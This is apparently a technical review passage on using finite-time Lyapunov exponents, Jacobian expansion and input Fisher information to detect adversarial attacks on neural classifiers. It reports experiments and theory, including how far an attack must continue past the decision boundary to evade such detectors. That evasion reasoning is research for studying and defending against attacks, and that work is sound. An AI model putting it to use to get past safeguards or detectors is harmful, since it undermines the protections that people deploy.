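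Storm and colleagues tested this by leaving the weights of two hidden layers random and training only the output weights. The error fell as the layers widened, but it was lower still when they trained the whole network. The experiment shows that a wide network can classify without forming ridges. The claim that ordinary wide networks work this way rests on theory, which predicts that the hidden weights barely change during training as the width goes to infinity.

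Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, reached similar conclusions with a related measure, the factor by which a network magnifies small areas or volumes. This differs from expansion because a layer that stretches one direction tenfold and shrinks another to a tenth has an expansion of 10 but leaves areas unchanged. They proved that in an infinitely wide random network with one hidden layer, magnification depends only on an input's distance from the origin, so it cannot follow a decision boundary unless the boundary is a sphere centred there. When they trained shallow networks of ordinary width on two-dimensional tasks, magnification increased along the decision boundaries.

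A detector based on the FTLE would therefore work poorly on a sufficiently wide network, because inputs on the boundary would score about the same as others. Storm and colleagues also suggest that wider networks may resist attack better because the ridges fade.

### Handwritten digits

Storm and colleagues trained a network on MNIST to an accuracy of 98.88%. It had 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons each and a softmax output. To map the 784-dimensional input space, they inserted a layer of two neurons just before the output, retrained only that layer and the output layer, and used the two neurons' values as coordinates. They computed the FTLEs from the full images. On the map, the images form ten clusters, one for each digit. The FTLE is very small or negative at the centres of the clusters and clearly higher in the areas around them.

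A two-dimensional map of so many dimensions can mislead, so Storm and colleagues also checked the FTLE against two measures that do not depend on the map. The first was the error rate on test images, which rises with the FTLE. The second was the entropy of the averaged predictions of ten networks with the same layout but different starting weights. This entropy is −Σ *p̄* ln *p̄*, where *p̄* is the average probability of a class and the sum is over the classes. It is 0 when all ten networks are certain that an image shows a 4. It is ln 2, or about 0.69, both when five networks are certain of a 4 and five of a 9, and when every network gives the two digits equal odds.

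Images with a high FTLE also had high entropy. The exponent therefore identifies images that are ambiguous for other networks of the same design too, so it reflects more than the position of one network's decision boundary.

Both correlations were measured on ordinary images. If the accuracy of 98.88% refers to the 10,000 test images, the error curve is based on only about 112 mistakes. Layers of 20 neurons are also very narrow, which makes ridges more likely. In wider MNIST networks, the average FTLE became positive and the differences between images shrank towards zero. Storm and colleagues report similar conclusions for CIFAR-10 and other network designs.

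### Along the path of an attack

The attack from 9 to 4 starts inside the cluster of 9s and proceeds in small steps. The FTLE rises as the attack approaches the boundary and falls beyond it. These altered images were not in the training data, so the ridge is not confined to the training examples. The direction of the attack also correlates with the direction of greatest stretching, as expected, since the attack searches for small changes with large effects.

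A rule that flags high FTLEs can therefore catch an attack that stops just past the boundary, but not one that continues until the image's FTLE resembles that of a genuine 4. Flagging low FTLEs as well would not solve the problem, because ordinary images near the centre of every class also have low FTLEs.

In the two-cloud classifier, the expansion from input to probability peaks at 1 on the boundary. Suppose a detector flags every input with an expansion above 0.5, which covers those within 0.44 units of the boundary. An attacker who starts from the centre of one class has to move 2 units to change the label, and 2.44 units, or 22% further, to escape the detector as well. The detector would also flag 5.2% of ordinary inputs. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would force the attacker to go 45% further than the boundary, but would flag about 14% of ordinary inputs.

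Testing such a detector only on attacks that stop at the boundary would make it look far better than it is. In Kalita and Singh's noise tests, too, only the weakest attacks left images less steady than clean ones. But Storm and colleagues plot only one attack path, so their plot doesn't show how quickly the FTLE falls beyond the boundary for other images and attacks.

### Neural ODEs

A neural ODE is a network with continuous depth in place of numbered layers. A small network computes the hidden state's velocity from its current position, and a solver follows the motion from time 0 to a final time *T*. A linear layer then turns the final position into an answer.

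Kuehn and Wöhrer trained two neural ODEs on 4,000 points arranged in two interlocking crescents, a standard test called two moons. Both ran from time 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. The first used one rule for the velocity throughout, and the second used five simpler rules in turn, each for two units of time.

Because the Jacobian is again a product with one matrix per step, Kuehn and Wöhrer could track the FTLE as the state moved. In the first model, the highest exponents occurred early, but the ridge took about half the running time to develop the curved shape of the decision boundary. For the second model, they also computed the exponent over the remaining time, and its ridge began curved and became almost straight. They conclude that the early motion straightens the border between the classes and the later motion moves the classes further apart.

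The final ridges lie close to the decision boundaries but not exactly on them, because the FTLE leaves out the last linear layer. At the ridge of the first model, small changes grow in every direction of the plane, whereas in the second model they grow in one direction and shrink in the other. The largest exponent alone does not show this difference.

### Penalizing early growth

Kuehn and Wöhrer then tried to make the models more robust by adding a penalty to the training loss:

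*γ* × average of max(*λ*, *δ*).

Here *λ* is the largest FTLE between time 0 and a chosen time *T*₁, and *γ* sets the strength of the penalty. The threshold *δ* is 0.05. When an input's exponent is below the threshold, its term is constant and so does not affect training.

| | One velocity rule | Five rules in succession |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of penalty, *γ* | 2 | 20 |
| Penalized period | 0 to 2 | 0 to 6 |
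| Growth allowed before the penalty acts | 10.5% | 35% |
| Effect on the ridge | disappears around the origin | blurs in the centre |

The computation needed for the penalty's gradient grows with the square of *T*₁, so stopping at time 2 instead of 10 reduces it by a factor of 25.

Kuehn and Wöhrer also tried penalizing the exponents over the whole period from 0 to 10, which hardly changed the decision boundary of either model. In the first model the exponents fell almost equally everywhere, and the last linear layer compensated. For example, halving all distances in the final state and doubling the weights of the linear layer lowers every FTLE by (ln 2)/10, or about 0.07, without changing any of the model's answers. A low exponent at a hidden layer therefore doesn't guarantee that the classifier is robust.

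In both models, penalizing only the early period widened the band of inputs with a predicted probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and the models still separated the two crescents. Kuehn and Wöhrer conclude that the training improves adversarial robustness, but they report no attack success rates or accuracy under attack, so the size of any improvement is unknown. Their evidence is a set of maps comparing one pair of models for each design.

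A wider band also doesn't necessarily make a network more robust, because robustness depends on the distance to the boundary, and the band can widen on both sides without moving the boundary. The more direct benefit of a wider band is that an attack that barely succeeds no longer produces a confident answer.

*Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025) trains the neural ODE inside an image classifier to be more stable when its starting value changes, and reports that the classifier becomes less vulnerable to attack. This gives some support for limiting growth in general, but the paper does not test Kuehn and Wöhrer's penalty on early exponents.

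After such training, a detector that looks for high FTLEs has less to find. Kuehn and Wöhrer suggest that attacks may instead be easier to detect in the wide band of low confidence, although they did not build a detector. In the two-cloud classifier, for example, halving the slope of the logit halves the peak expansion, from 1 to 0.5, without moving the boundary. Suppose a detector flags every input whose predicted class has a probability below 0.9. Halving the slope increases the distance an attacker must move from a class centre to get past the detector from 2.55 to 3.10 units, but it also raises the share of ordinary inputs flagged from 6.8% to 18%.

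This detector needs only the output probabilities. If flattening the ridge works as intended, it may make the Jacobian less useful for detection and ordinary confidence more useful.

Panahi and colleagues fine-tuned a small network on two moons with the opposite aim of concentrating the expansion of its last hidden layer at the boundary. In a copy that continued with ordinary cross-entropy training, 19.2% of 4,813 test points had a higher expansion than the nearest point on the boundary. With the new training, the share was 0.12%, and accuracy hardly changed. A high FTLE would be a much more reliable sign of a nearby boundary in such a network, but checking for one would still miss attacks that went well past the boundary.

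### Larger networks

Few experiments have examined whether the same patterns occur in networks of realistic size. Storm and colleagues leave residual networks and transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to future work. Kuehn and Wöhrer leave images to future work. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found that deep residual networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also magnify volumes near decision boundaries, but they call their results preliminary.

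In *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems*, Rothauge, Hu and colleagues (2019) tracked small changes to CIFAR-10 images through 56- and 110-layer residual networks (ResNets). Adversarial changes grew abruptly towards the end of the last stage, while random changes did not. Yet most singular values of the individual residual units were 1, and these values differed only slightly between images.

Similar layers can produce very different total growth, depending on whether successive layers stretch the same direction. A detector that measures each layer separately could miss this difference, but the Jacobian of the whole network includes it.

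Other studies have measured exponents in large pretrained networks without showing where the high values lie relative to a boundary. *Analysis on the Nonlinear Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) estimated them for ResNet-101 on 8,733 photographs. It warns that even 101 layers may be too few for an arbitrary perturbation to align with the fastest-growing direction. Kent's susceptibility ratios also come from full-sized residual networks, but are averages over many inputs.

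In *Exploiting Chaotic Dynamics as Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Akashi and colleagues (2024) computed FTLEs for a pretrained ResNet50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class. The exponents were positive overall. Changes to the input grew in the early pooling layer and the four main stages after it, then shrank in the final pooling layer, which averages features before the network makes its prediction. A score taken before that layer could therefore differ considerably from one taken after it.

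In the same study, Liu and colleagues tested BERT-mini, a small four-layer transformer, on film reviews. Its exponents were positive overall and in each layer, and training had increased them. They also depended on padding, the filler tokens that bring short texts up to a standard length. Perturbations were more likely to shrink in reviews with more padding. A detector for text would have to correct for length, or it might flag reviews just for being long.

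## When high sensitivity marks a decision boundary and when it does not

The ridges in these experiments lie on or near decision boundaries, but experiments alone cannot establish that they always will. Panahi and colleagues worked out when they do for equally common classes that form round Gaussian clouds of the same width. They assume that training has reached the lowest possible loss, and show that the pattern of expansion differs depending on whether it is measured at the probabilities, the logits or the last hidden layer.

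Whether the input direction in which perturbations grow fastest points straight across the decision boundary and whether growth is greatest at the boundary are separate questions. For the class probabilities in one example with Gaussian classes, the direction always points straight across, but the amount of growth is less predictable.

### Two classes, measured at the probabilities

In the two-cloud classifier, the expansion from input to probability is α*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the second class and α is the distance between the centres divided by σ². Panahi and colleagues also write it in terms of *r*, the signed distance from the boundary:

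expansion = (α/4) sech²(α*r*/2).

The function sech² is a bell-shaped curve that equals 1 at zero and falls towards 0 on both sides. If the centres are two units apart and σ is 1, then α is 2, and the expansion is 0.5 on the boundary and 0.21 one unit away. The expansion peaks at α/4 and halves at a distance of about 1.76/α from the boundary, so classes further apart produce a taller and narrower ridge.

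A network with one hidden layer takes three steps to reach the probabilities, so its FTLE is (ln 0.5)/3, or −0.23, on the boundary and −0.52 one unit away. Both values are negative, which means the network shrinks every small change even on the boundary, and a rule that flags only positive exponents would flag no inputs.

The two formulas for the expansion agree. One unit from the boundary, *p* is 0.881, and 2 × 0.881 × 0.119 is 0.21. The formula with *p* also implies that, in this model, sorting inputs from highest to lowest FTLE gives the same order as sorting them from lowest to highest confidence, because *p*(1 − *p*) always shrinks as confidence rises. Panahi and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. Detectors based on the two scores would have the same AUC on any set of inputs, whether adversarial, improbable or ordinary, so computing the Jacobian would not improve detection.

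This also holds approximately for some image classifiers. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) assumed that the lengths of the logits' gradients vary little between classes and between inputs. Under that assumption, for any number of classes, the gradient of the correct class's probability *p* has a length roughly proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). For ten classes, the upper and lower limits of their approximation differ by only 34%. Measurements of one fully connected network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images closely followed the predicted curve.

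In their experiments, the network misclassified most of the images with the highest Jacobian norms, but some other misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones. The same formula explains these low norms. When a network is confidently wrong, it gives the correct class a probability *p* near 0, so *p*(1 − *p*) is as small as when the network is confidently right.

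Any test of an FTLE detector that measures sensitivity at the output probabilities therefore needs the network's confidence as a baseline. The detector can beat this baseline only if the steepness of the logits differs between inputs in a useful way.

### Classes with different spreads

In the two-cloud model, the ridge lies exactly on the boundary because the logit rises at the same rate everywhere. Panahi and colleagues extend the result to curved boundaries, provided the probability depends on the distance from the boundary in the same way. This condition generally fails when the classes have different spreads.

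Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, studied a closely related measure of how fast the class probabilities change. For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, the measure peaks exactly on the decision boundary. Otherwise, its peaks are typically a small distance from the boundary.

A one-dimensional example shows the same displacement in the expansion. Suppose the first class has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean 3 and standard deviation 2. The best possible logit is then 0.375(*x* + 1)² − 2.19, with slope 0.75(*x* + 1).

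| Input *x* | Probability of second class | Slope of logit | Expansion at the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.42 (boundary) | 0.50 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| 1.63 (peak) | 0.60 | 1.97 | 0.47 |
| 2.42 | 0.90 | 2.57 | 0.23 |

The peak is 0.2 units from the boundary and only about 5% higher than the value on it, which would be hard to see on a map. The effect on a ranking is larger. The network is 90% confident at both −1 and 2.42, but the expansion is zero at the first input and half its peak value at the second, so the FTLE and confidence no longer rank inputs in the same order. This difference reflects the shapes of the two classes, not tampering, so it doesn't make the FTLE the better score.

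### Three or more classes

With three classes, part of the boundary can be a valley in sensitivity instead of a ridge. Panahi and colleagues put the class centres at the corners of an equilateral triangle, so three boundaries run outward from its middle, each separating two classes. At any point on a boundary, the two leading classes have the same probability, *a*, and the third has 1 − 2*a*. The value of *a* is 1/3 where the boundaries meet and approaches 1/2 far from that point.

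Whether the expansion rises or falls as an input moves off the boundary depends on the sign of

*ψ* = 1 − 6*a* + 3(1 − 2*a*)²/(3*a* − 1).

The boundary is a local maximum when *ψ* is negative and a local minimum when *ψ* is positive. At *a* = 0.35, *ψ* = 1 − 2.1 + 5.4 = 4.3, and at *a* = 0.40, *ψ* = 1 − 2.4 + 0.6 = −0.8. The sign changes at *a* = (√57 − 3)/12, or about 0.379.

The following values come from the full formula, with centres two units apart and σ equal to 1.

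| Tied probability | Expansion on the boundary | Expansion half a unit to either side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.495 | 0.541 |
| 0.40 | 0.566 | 0.513 |

The valley arises because a probability changes fastest when it is near one half. Close to the meeting point, each class has a probability of about a third. A step towards one of the centres raises that class's probability towards one half, so sensitivity increases even though the input is moving away from the boundary.

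In this example the valley extends only 0.26 units from the meeting point, and about 1.7% of ordinary inputs fall within that distance. For ten classes whose centres are all equally far apart, Panahi and colleagues' general formula gives the switch at a probability of 0.30 for each of the two tied classes, if the other eight are equally likely. An accurate image classifier probably produces few ties that low.

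Those few inputs are the most ambiguous, however, and expansion and confidence give conflicting results for them too. At the meeting point, confidence is 1/3, its lowest possible value, and the expansion is 0.47. Far out along a boundary, confidence approaches 1/2 and the expansion approaches 0.71, its upper limit. A detector based on confidence would therefore rank the three-way tie as more suspicious than a two-way tie, and one based on the FTLE would do the opposite.

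Panahi and colleagues confirmed the switch with a small tanh network trained on 21,000 points. As predicted, the network's expansion had a minimum on the boundary when the tied probability was 0.35 and a maximum there when it was 0.40.

### Logits and the training loss

One step before the probabilities, whether there is a ridge depends on the training loss. With cross-entropy, the best logit for two equal clouds is α*r*, which has the same slope everywhere, so there is no ridge. Panahi and colleagues compare this with squared error, using targets of −1 for one class and +1 for the other. The best output is then 2*p* − 1, which equals tanh(α*r*/2) and levels off on both sides of the boundary. Its expansion is twice that of the probabilities and peaks in the same place.

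| Distance from boundary (α = 2) | Probability | Logit, squared error | Logit, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.071 | 2.00 |

The two networks have the same boundary and agree on the label of every input. Their outputs differ because squared error penalizes an output of 5 when the target is 1, so the output has to flatten out. Cross-entropy does not impose this limit, so the optimal logit keeps growing as the evidence for a class grows. An FTLE detector applied to the logits of the cross-entropy network could do no better than chance.

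Logits trained with cross-entropy rarely have such a uniform slope in practice, but the slope is not necessarily steepest at the boundary. In the example with unequal spreads, the slope of the logit is 1.81 on the boundary and 2.57 at *x* = 2.42, where the network is 90% confident. A rule that flagged steep logits would therefore select the confident input over the ambiguous one.

The training loss also matters for interpreting the earlier experiments. Kuehn and Wöhrer used squared error, as did Storm and colleagues in their experiment with a circular boundary. Both groups measured expansion before the last layer, so the theorem about logits does not apply directly to their maps. Still, squared error is the loss for which theory predicts a ridge in the logits, one layer later.

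Comparisons of whole networks also depend on whether sensitivity is measured before or after the softmax. Novak and colleagues found that Jacobian norms predicted test performance less well at the logits than at the probabilities. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) links sensitivity before the softmax to test loss, and reports that measuring it after the softmax makes a large difference.

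### Hidden layers and the readout

The last hidden layer usually has many units, and the final linear layer, or readout, combines their values into logits. A single logit is a weighted sum of these values, so only changes along the direction of the weights affect it. The expansion of the hidden layer includes changes in every direction, so it can be large where the classifier's output hardly changes.

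Panahi and colleagues construct an example with two hidden values, tanh(*x*₁) and tanh(2(*x*₁ − 1)), where *x*₁ is the first of two input numbers. The second hidden value has a readout weight of zero, so the logit is tanh(*x*₁) and the boundary is at *x*₁ = 0.

| *x*₁ | Slope of first hidden value | Slope of second hidden value | Hidden expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.42 | 0.003 | 0.42 |
| 0 (boundary) | 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.01 |
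| 1 | 0.42 | 2.00 | 2.04 |

Hidden expansion is the square root of the sum of the two squared slopes. It is twice as high at *x*₁ = 1 as on the boundary, entirely because of a value the classifier never uses. A detector that used this layer to find the boundary would therefore flag inputs at *x*₁ = 1 before inputs on the boundary. The inputs at −1 and 1 are equally far from the boundary and the classifier assigns them equal confidence, yet their hidden expansions differ by a factor of almost five.

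Growth that the readout does not use can still matter, because a change to the readout could make it affect the logit. If further training gave the second hidden value a weight of 0.1, the slope of the logit at *x*₁ = 1 would rise from 0.42 to 0.62, which could not be predicted from the original logit alone.

A ridge carries over from the logit to the hidden layer if a further condition holds. At every input off the boundary, the whole hidden expansion must be smaller than the part of that expansion that the readout uses at the nearest boundary point. The example violates this condition because 2.04 is larger than 1.00. In trained networks, the ridges can stay closer to the boundary, as they did in Kuehn and Wöhrer's neural ODEs.

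### Distance to the boundary

An attacker needs to know how far away the boundary is, and sensitivity alone does not determine that. For a network with one logit, Panahi and colleagues estimate the distance with the linear robustness radius:

radius = |logit| / length of the logit's gradient.

Dividing the logit by the length of its gradient gives a radius, which is how far the input would have to move for the logit to reach zero if it kept falling at its current rate. Suppose one input has a logit of 4 and a gradient of length 8, and another has a logit of 0.2 and a gradient of length 1. The first is eight times as sensitive, but its radius is 0.5, while the second's is 0.2. Ranking the two by finite-time Lyapunov exponent (FTLE) would put the first input at the top, even though by this estimate it is farther from the decision boundary.

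In the two-cloud classifier trained with cross-entropy, the radius is |α*r*|/α, which is exactly the distance to the boundary. The gradient is the same for every input, so only the logit shows which inputs are close to the boundary. With squared error, the radius is sinh(α|*r*|)/α. For α = 2, that gives 1.8 at a true distance of 1 and 13.6 at a true distance of 2. The radius overestimates the distance because the logit is nearly flat far from the boundary and steepens towards it.

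With more than two classes, the gap between the top logit and another class's logit replaces the logit in the formula, and the radius is the smallest over all the other classes. If the attack has a max-norm budget, the sum of the gradient's absolute entries replaces its L2 norm. Suppose the gap for a CIFAR-10 image is 1 and each of the 3,072 entries of the gradient is 0.01. The radius is then 1.8 in L2 norm but 0.033, or about 8/255, in max norm.

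Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, tested whether a small gap between the two highest logits is enough, without any gradient, to identify images within a max-norm distance of 8/255 from the decision boundary. They used 32 networks trained on both adversarial and ordinary images, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100. For each test image, they ran an attack that searches for the nearest point on the boundary and recorded that point's distance from the image.

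It did for 30 of the networks, with AUCs between 0.93 and 0.98. Their rank correlations between gap and distance ranged from 0.68 to 0.85, so between 84% and 93% of image pairs had the same order by gap as by distance. The two exceptions, both CIFAR-10 networks, had correlations of 0.28 and 0.43 and AUCs of 0.67 and 0.83. For these, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network that used the last hidden layer to estimate the distance, which raised the AUCs to 0.88 and 0.94.

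They suggest that the gap works when the hidden layers preserve distances across the boundary, up to a common scale. The gradient then varies little between inputs, as in the two-cloud model with cross-entropy, so dividing the gap by the gradient would hardly change the ranking. The exceptions show that this doesn't always hold. Dividing by the gradient might help in those cases, but Ngnawé and colleagues did not test the linear radius.

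Unlike an adversarial-example detector, their method is meant to find ordinary images that an attacker could easily change. Such images may be genuine and correctly labelled. The method is also of little use for networks without adversarial training, because nearly every image is close to the boundary and there are few safe ones to distinguish.

### Training a network to put its ridge on the boundary

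Panahi and colleagues' fine-tuning on two moons tries to remove the mismatch between the hidden layer and the readout. They first trained a network with layers of four neurons using cross-entropy, and then continued with two copies. One copy kept the same loss. The other had three additional penalties:

- one for expansion along the readout's direction that fails to fall off away from the boundary;
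- one for hidden expansion that the readout ignores;
- one for changes to the logits of the original network.

With these penalties, 0.12% of test points instead of 19.20% had greater hidden expansion than their nearest boundary point. These 6 points were about 0.0001 units from the boundary.

The first penalty stayed at zero throughout the recorded fine-tuning, so the improvement must have come from the other two penalties, most likely because they suppressed growth that the readout does not use. That fits the constructed example, where the growth the readout uses already peaked on the boundary, but the unused growth hid the peak.

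The median linear robustness radius was 2.18 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.95 in the other copy. Panahi and colleagues count this as improved robustness, but the evidence is weak, and they did not attack either network to check. The true distances to the boundary probably did not double, because the third penalty discouraged the boundary from moving and accuracy hardly differed. Fine-tuning also made the logit flatter away from the boundary, which raises the linear radius by itself, as the squared-error example shows.

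### From Gaussian clouds to images

The small Gaussian tests match the theory closely. With two classes, a network with four hidden neurons trained on 20,000 points reached 83.67% accuracy, compared with 83.69% for the best possible classifier on the same test points. The network's average expansion peaked at 0.507 instead of 0.5, and its boundary was off by an average of 0.02 units. But 20,000 points densely cover the relevant part of a plane, and no dataset could cover a 3,072-dimensional space that densely.

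The theorems require every input to have some chance of occurring. A network with the lowest possible loss must then give the right probability at every input, which also determines its gradient. But photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Elsewhere, the loss doesn't determine the network's output or gradient, and many altered or improbable images may lie there.

Image classes also overlap much less than the Gaussian clouds, where even the best classifier gets about 16% of points wrong. A person can name the object in most photographs with near certainty, so the true class probabilities are close to 0 or 1 for almost every real image. The height and position of a ridge between two image classes therefore depend mainly on how the network's output changes across the gap between them, which the Gaussian formula cannot predict.

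The hidden-layer results are narrower still. They cover a single logit, and the theorem that guarantees a ridge after fine-tuning requires the readout to use all the hidden expansion at every point of the boundary, so a network with hundreds of hidden values would have to respond to only one input direction there. The closest check on images is Novak and colleagues' comparison with *p*(1 − *p*). It concerns the probabilities and used a fully connected network, whereas convolutional networks and transformers now classify most images.

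## Detectors based on Fisher information

The expansion at the output probabilities gives equal weight to a change from 0.50 to 0.51 and one from 0.01 to 0.02, although the second doubles a class's probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence gives more weight to the second. If a change to the input turns the probabilities *p* into *q*, the divergence is Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ/*q*ₖ), summed over the classes. With two classes, it is 0.0002 for the first change and 0.0031 for the second. The Fisher information matrix of an input describes how fast this divergence grows as the input changes, and a detector can use the matrix's eigenvalues instead of the expansion.

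### From KL divergence to the input Fisher matrix

Take an input *x* and a small change *δ*, and let *g*ₖ be the gradient of ln *p*ₖ with respect to the input. The first-order term of the divergence is −Σ *p*ₖ*g*ₖ·*δ*. It is zero, because *p*ₖ*g*ₖ is the gradient of *p*ₖ and the probabilities always add up to 1. The second-order term is what remains:

KL ≈ ½ *δ*ᵀ*Fδ*, where *F* = Σ *p*ₖ*g*ₖ*g*ₖᵀ.

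*F* is the input Fisher matrix. In statistics, Fisher information usually describes how much can be learned from data about a model's parameters. Here, the input replaces the parameters.

Each *g*ₖ equals the gradient of logit *k* minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. *F* is therefore the covariance matrix of the logit gradients under the network's own probabilities, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, prove. Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Geometry*, use an equivalent form with the Jacobian of the logits, *J*:

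*F* = *J*ᵀ(diag(*p*) − *pp*ᵀ)*J*.

The factor in brackets sits between *J*ᵀ and *J* and applies weights given by the output probabilities. Without it, the Fisher matrix would be *J*ᵀ*J*, whose largest eigenvalue is the squared expansion at the logits.

For two classes, let *z* be the gap between the logits and *p* the probability of one class. *F* then has a single non-zero eigenvalue:

*p*(1 − *p*) × (length of *z*'s gradient)².

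Suppose *p* is 0.9 and the gradient has length 2. The eigenvalue is 0.09 × 4 = 0.36, so moving the input by 0.1 along the gradient should produce a divergence of ½ × 0.36 × 0.01 = 0.0018. The exact value is 0.0019 if the move lowers *p* and 0.0017 if it raises *p*.

The approximation can also help with larger changes. Cavanagh and colleagues replaced single tokens in 200 messages to a fictional bank's chatbot and measured how much each edit changed a small language model's next-token probabilities. That change had an average rank correlation of 0.21 with the ordinary distance between the two prompts, and 0.84 with the Fisher distance added up along the straight line between them. A detector could not compute the Fisher distance, because it receives only the altered input.

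### What the weighting adds and hides

The weighting removes or nearly removes two kinds of growth that don't affect the answer but that the Jacobian of the logits counts in full. A change that raises every logit equally leaves the probabilities as they were, and *F* gives it a length of zero. A change that only reorders classes with negligible probability gets almost no weight.

But the weighting also hides steep logits at confident inputs. Suppose one input has a logit gap of 1 and a gradient of length 1, and another has a gap of 10 and a gradient of length 20. The linear robustness radius is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second, which puts the second twice as close to the boundary. Yet its Fisher eigenvalue is only 0.018, compared with 0.197 for the first. Zhang and colleagues show more generally that, at high confidence, the top eigenvalue is roughly *e*^(−gap) times the squared length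 of the gap's gradient. They interpret a small eigenvalue as a sign of a stable, robust region, but here the second input has both the smaller eigenvalue and the smaller robustness radius.

The expansion at the probabilities has the same fault in a worse form, since for two classes it is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*) and its square to *p*²(1 − *p*)². In the two-cloud classifier, the attacked image's expansion was about 1/750 of the value on the boundary, while the square root of its Fisher eigenvalue, the comparable quantity, was 1/27 of the boundary value. Using the Fisher eigenvalue does not improve the ranking, however, because it still sorts that model's inputs exactly as confidence does.

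Zhang and colleagues use the eigenvalue to rate whole networks, and their figures show how strongly confidence can dominate it. For a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10, the top eigenvalue averaged 0.09, which has a reciprocal of about 11, but the reciprocals of the individual eigenvalues averaged 97,686. A few very confident images with eigenvalues near zero probably account for most of that average.

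### The detector of Zhao and colleagues

Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, began with an attack that moves the image along the eigenvector of the Fisher information matrix with the largest eigenvalue. A small change of fixed length increases the divergence most in this direction. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so they choose the one that raises the training loss. On CIFAR-10, the smallest change that made the network misclassify an image had an average L2 norm of 1.06 with this attack and 1.11 with the plain gradient.

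They then compared the top eigenvalue with the size of the smallest successful attack for 800 test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attack size needed fell steadily as the logarithm of the eigenvalue rose, so the eigenvalue is a reasonable measure of how vulnerable an image is. Using it to detect attacks also requires assuming that attacked images end up where the eigenvalue is high. In the examples that Zhao and colleagues plot, eigenvalues rose along the path of the attack. Storm and colleagues followed the FTLE from a 9 to a 4 and found that it also rose at first, then fell beyond the boundary.

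*F* is too big to store for a large image, but power iteration and the Lanczos algorithm need only its product with a vector, Σ *p*ₖ(*g*ₖ·*v*)*g*ₖ. For ImageNet, Zhao and colleagues also replaced the sum over 1,000 classes with about 200 random draws from the network's probabilities. The table lists how long their attack took with each method.

| Method | CIFAR-10, seconds | ImageNet, seconds |
|---|---|---|
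| Full eigendecomposition | 1.49 | not feasible |
| Lanczos | 0.30 | 58.6 |
| Lanczos with sampled classes | 0.15 | 7.2 |
| Power iteration | 0.28 | 47.8 |
| Power iteration with sampled classes | 0.25 | 3.2 |

They found that sampling classes did not weaken the attack. Sampling could be riskier for a detector, which needs the size of the eigenvalue as well as the direction of its eigenvector. If there are two classes and the predicted one has a probability of 0.999, almost the whole eigenvalue comes from the unlikely class. There is an 82% chance that 200 draws all miss that class, which makes the estimate about a thousand times too small. They reported detection results only for MNIST and CIFAR-10, where they did not sample.

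With few classes, there is now a simpler way to find the non-zero eigenvalues of *F*. Zhang and colleagues, and Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, build a small matrix that has the same non-zero eigenvalues. Its entry for classes *j* and *k* is √(*p*ⱼ*p*ₖ) *g*ⱼ·*g*ₖ. For CIFAR-10 it is 10 by 10, while *F* is 3,072 by 3,072. Building it takes one gradient per class, which is still a lot of computation for ImageNet.

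Zhao and colleagues computed the 20 largest eigenvalues for each image and used them to train a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. The positive examples were attacked images, and the negative examples were clean images and images with random noise. They compared the random forest with a detector that combines two older scores, one for how densely training images surround the input and one for the uncertainty of a Bayesian version of the network on that input. The table gives the AUCs.

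| Attack | MNIST, Fisher | MNIST, older scores | CIFAR-10, Fisher | CIFAR-10, older scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 0.961 | 0.824 | 0.802 | 0.764 |
| One step towards a chosen wrong class | 0.985 | 0.958 | 0.937 | 0.945 |
| Optimization | 0.957 | 0.954 | 0.995 | 0.938 |
| Repeated gradient steps | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 0.989 |
| Top Fisher eigenvector | 0.931 | 0.860 | 0.980 | 0.935 |

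The Fisher detector did better in nine of the ten comparisons, though some of the leads are tiny. The comparisons lack a baseline that uses the network's confidence. A random forest trained on the ten output probabilities might have detected many of the same inputs without computing gradients, because the two-class eigenvalue contains the factor *p*(1 − *p*).

Using twenty eigenvalues as features is also strange. The vectors *g*ₖ satisfy Σ *p*ₖ*g*ₖ = 0, so the Fisher information matrix of a network with ten classes has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues. The other eleven features could contain only rounding error.

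A random forest can learn to flag unusually low eigenvalues as easily as unusually high ones. This may explain the good results on attacks that use repeated gradient steps, which tend to produce confident mistakes. On MNIST, the Bayesian uncertainty score by itself had an AUC of 0.25 for this attack, so attacked images usually looked more certain than clean ones. Because the detector is so flexible, it may also learn patterns specific to the attacks in its training set.

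Zhao and colleagues tested this on MNIST by training the forest on one attack and testing it on the others.

| Attack used in training | AUC on the same attack | AUC on the other four |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 0.943 | 0.908–0.921 |
| One step towards a chosen wrong class | 0.990 | 0.978–0.986 |
| Optimization | 0.969 | 0.952–0.972 |
| Repeated gradient steps | 0.986 | 0.960–0.981 |
| Top Fisher eigenvector | 0.897 | 0.895–0.915 |

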